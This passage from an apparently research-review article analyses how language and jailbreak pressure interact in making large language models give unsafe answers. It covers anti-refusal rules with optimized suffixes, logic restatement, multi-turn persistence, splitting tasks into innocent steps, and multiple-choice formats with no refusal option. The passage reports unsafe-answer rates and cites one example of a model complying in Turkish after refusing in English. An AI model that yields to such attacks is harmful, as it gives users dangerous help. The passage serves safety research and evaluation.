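| Swahili | 7.9% | 83.5% | 13.5 → 2.0 | 6.3% | 43.5% | 7.1 → 2.0 |
| Javanese | 8.6% | 71.4% | 14.7 → 1.0 | 11.4% | 52.4% | 13.4 → 2.8 |
| Average outside English | 10.2% | 80.9% | 17.8 → 1.6 | 6.0% | 40.7% | 6.6 → 1.7 |

Measured in odds, the language effect was smaller under instruction pressure in all 18 comparisons. If switching from English had raised the odds of an unsafe answer by the same factor with pressure as without it, GPT-4 would have answered unsafely about 72% of the time outside English under pressure. The actual rate was 41%. Deng and colleagues say that other languages boost the attack, which is true for GPT-4 in percentage points, since the gap between English and other languages grew from 5 to 12 points. They also suggest that the instruction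 dominates the model's decision, so language has little influence.

The plain English rates rest on two unsafe answers from ChatGPT and three from GPT-4, so the first number in each pair is very uncertain. Comparing the three low-resource languages with the three high-resource ones avoids this problem. The ratio of their unsafe rates also fell, from 3.9 to 0.85 in ChatGPT and from 3.0 to 1.2 in GPT-4, so the English baseline doesn't explain the shrinkage.

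A ceiling may explain some of the shrinkage in ChatGPT. The 45 doubtful MultiJail prompts read as harmless. If no answer to them could count as unsafe, the highest possible unsafe rate would be about 86%, and ChatGPT came close to that in most languages. Leaving those prompts out would raise its average ratio under pressure from 1.6 to about 3.2, which is still far below 17.8. GPT-4 was far below any ceiling, so its results are the better test, though mixing easy and hard prompts probably explains part of the shrinkage there too.

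A bigger weakness of the design is that the added instruction was in English and much longer than the request. A pressured "Bengali" prompt was therefore mostly English text, and the model may have treated it more like an English prompt. When Deng and colleagues machine-translated the instruction, ChatGPT's average rate outside English fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, below the 72.1% in English. The drop was largest in low-resource languages. The researchers think ChatGPT didn't fully understand the translated instruction, which matches the fourth row of the toy table, but a garbled translation would have had the same effect.

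### Pressure over several turns

A user can also apply pressure by persisting over several turns. Marx and Dunaiski found that English had the lowest rate of harmful answers in every model when they sent single requests. Over several turns, English had the highest average rate, at 73%, followed by Afrikaans (69%), Swahili (62%), Zulu (49%) and Xhosa (46%).

They attribute the low rates in Zulu and Xhosa to poor machine translation, since the models also gave more irrelevant and garbled answers in these languages. But when native speakers led the conversations, the rate rose to 62% in Zulu and 88% in English, widening the gap from 24 points to 26. The comparison is rough because the speakers tested only three of the seven models, but better wording alone doesn't seem to bring Zulu up to the English rate.

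Marx and Dunaiski also compare their low single-request rates in Swahili with ChatGPT's 83.49% in 2023 and conclude that developers have improved their models' safeguards. But the 83.49% comes from MultiJail's pressured condition. The rate for plain requests was 7.94%, so the comparison shows no clear improvement in Swahili.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that use tools. An automated attacker split each harmful task into innocent-looking steps, adapted when the model refused, and had up to ten attempts. The researchers estimated how likely each new attempt was to succeed compared with English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any of six other languages. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu, apparently because it used the tools less well in those languages.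 So under sustained pressure, models were not consistently easier to break in languages with less training data.

A system prompt that stressed safety had a more uniform effect, cutting Qwen3-Next's harmful task score by between 33% and 41% in all seven languages.

### Two attacks on six models

The broadest comparison comes from Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*. They tested six models in ten languages on HarmBench and AdvBench, with plain requests and two kinds of attack. One restates the request in formal logic. The other adds rules against refusing and a string of text optimized to make the model agree. These are the rates of unsafe answers on HarmBench, with Bengali, Swahili and Telugu averaged as the low-resource group:

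| Model | Plain: English / low-resource | Logic: English / low-resource | Rules: English / low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% / 5.8% | 61.0% / 59.8% | 15.0% / 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% / 3.3% | 6.0% / 14.7% | 0% / 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% / 40.2% | 66.5% / 43.2% | 47.5% / 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% / 49.7% | 74.0% / 37.5% | 94.5% / 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.0% / 30.2% | 59.5% / 38.5% | 99.5% / 80.7% |
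| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% / 36.3% | 80.0% / 27.2% | 99.0% / 72.0% |

Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to attacks. This fits the three smaller open models well, since all three were much safer in English when asked plainly and much less safe in English under both attacks. Neither a shared ceiling nor a mix of easy and hard requests can produce this reversal. The researchers suggest that a model has to know a language well to follow the attack prompt. Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 35% on a multiple-choice exam in Swahili, where guessing gives about 25%, and the logic attack even lowered its unsafe rate in Swahili from 17% to 12%.

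The paper reports no separate rate for invalid answers, so useless answers may account for some of the lower rates. The labels are also less certain in these languages. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers hadn't found a Swahili speaker to check them. In a separate ten-language test by government AI safety institutes, automatic judges differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

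GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. Language made little difference with plain requests but a large difference under the rules attack, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 15% of the time in English and 82% in Bengali. Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English under the attack, though it gave some without the attack. In one published example, it refused in English to explain how to disable the GPS tracker on a rental scooter but complied with the same request in Turkish.

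The most likely reason is that the developers had trained these models to resist this kind of prompt, mostly in English. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the data that would confirm this, but the results match the last row of the toy table, where safety training to resist the instruction doesn't carry over to other languages. In that case, the attack works through competing objectives, and mismatched generalization explains the gap between languages under attack.

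Llama 3.1 70B comes closest to the pattern for separate causes in the second row, but only under the rules attack. Its odds ratio rose from 4.3 to 6.2, which is a small change with 200 prompts per language. Under the logic attack, the result for the same model reversed.

Defences transferred across languages better in the stronger models. Atil and colleagues told each model to review its own answer and revise it if it was unsafe. Under the rules attack, this removed at least 94% of Sonnet 4's unsafe answers in every language that had any. GPT-4o's unsafe rate in Bengali fell from 82% to about 25%. The same instruction raised Qwen 2.5 7B's unsafe rate on plain English requests from 11.5% to 27.5%, so a model may need to be fairly capable to benefit.

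### Questions with no way to refuse

*When Choices Become Risks* (April 2026) applied pressure through the answer format. It turned 300 harmful how-to questions into multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no option to refuse. When the prompt told the model to pick an option and explain it, the average rate of harmful answers across 15 model settings rose from 5.0% to 56.3% in Chinese and from 6.0% to 55.9% in English.

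The pressure therefore had almost the same effect in both languages. This only weakly supports separate causes, because there was hardly any language gap to begin with, and individual models differed a lot. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 72.3% in Chinese and 96.7% in English, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 39.0% and 21.3%.

A gap between Chinese and English appeared when the prompt also demanded a concrete procedure. The average fell to 35.0% in Chinese but only to 50.8% in English, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 6.0% in Chinese and 49.7% in English. Both languages have plenty of training text, so an instruction can have different effects across languages even when a shortage of text isn't a plausible reason.

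Adding a fifth option, to refuse, was a direct test of competing objectives, because it let the model follow the format and decline. These are the rates of harmful answers in English, the only language in which the study tried it:

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
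| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

For five of the six models, this is about the clearest sign of competing objectives in any of these studies. The harmful question and its original options stayed the same, and the models refused again once refusing no longer conflicted with the task. The extra option also makes refusing seem acceptable, which may account for some of the effect. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option only 2% of the time, so a conflict with the format can't be its main problem.

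More training also worked. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 210 harmful questions in this format, paired with refusals, and 210 harmless ones. Harmful answers to 60 new Chinese questions fell from 65% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 harmless questions. Mismatched generalization predicts this result if the original safety training failed to cover the format rather than the language. But the fine-tuning could also have strengthened refusal enough to outweigh the competing objective, so the result doesn't identify the cause. The paper describes the failure as a competition between objectives but acknowledges that its formats don't isolate such a competition.

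Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, interpret a similar result the other way. They combined several kinds of pressure on one model and argue that safety training had covered each kind alone but not the combination. But pressures that simply add together would produce much the same result. In the toy formula, one pull of 1.5 leaves refusal at 82% and three lower it to 18%, with no gap in training. Ifebi and colleagues describe refusal as a threshold, and a sharp threshold would make the drop even more sudden.

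### A cleaner test

A better analysis would compare each request with itself, which removes the distortion from mixing easy and hard ones:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{1-P(\text{refuse})} = a_i - \beta_{\text{lang}} - \beta_{\text{inst}} - \beta_{\text{both}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the log-odds for request $i$ in English without the instruction. The next term applies when the request is in the other language, the one after it applies when the request carries the instruction, and $\beta_{\text{both}}$ applies only when both are true. If the two effects are additive, $\beta_{\text{both}}$ is zero.

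Experiments should vary the language of the instruction separately from the language of the request. Zhou and colleagues did something close to this by keeping the requests the same and translating either the part of the prompt that asks for something or the part that names the harmful content. For Spanish, refusal rates differed by 13.7 points in Mistral Small 4 depending on which part was translated, but by less than 2 points in GPT-5.4-mini. This design loses many requests, since only 190 of their 300 passed the checks in all nine language combinations.

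The instruction should be one that developers are unlikely to have trained against, and native speakers should translate it. The test also needs more prompts than most of these studies used. With 300 requests in each of the four conditions and refusal rates like those in the first two rows of the toy table, researchers could reliably detect an interaction only if it changed the odds ratio by a factor of almost three.
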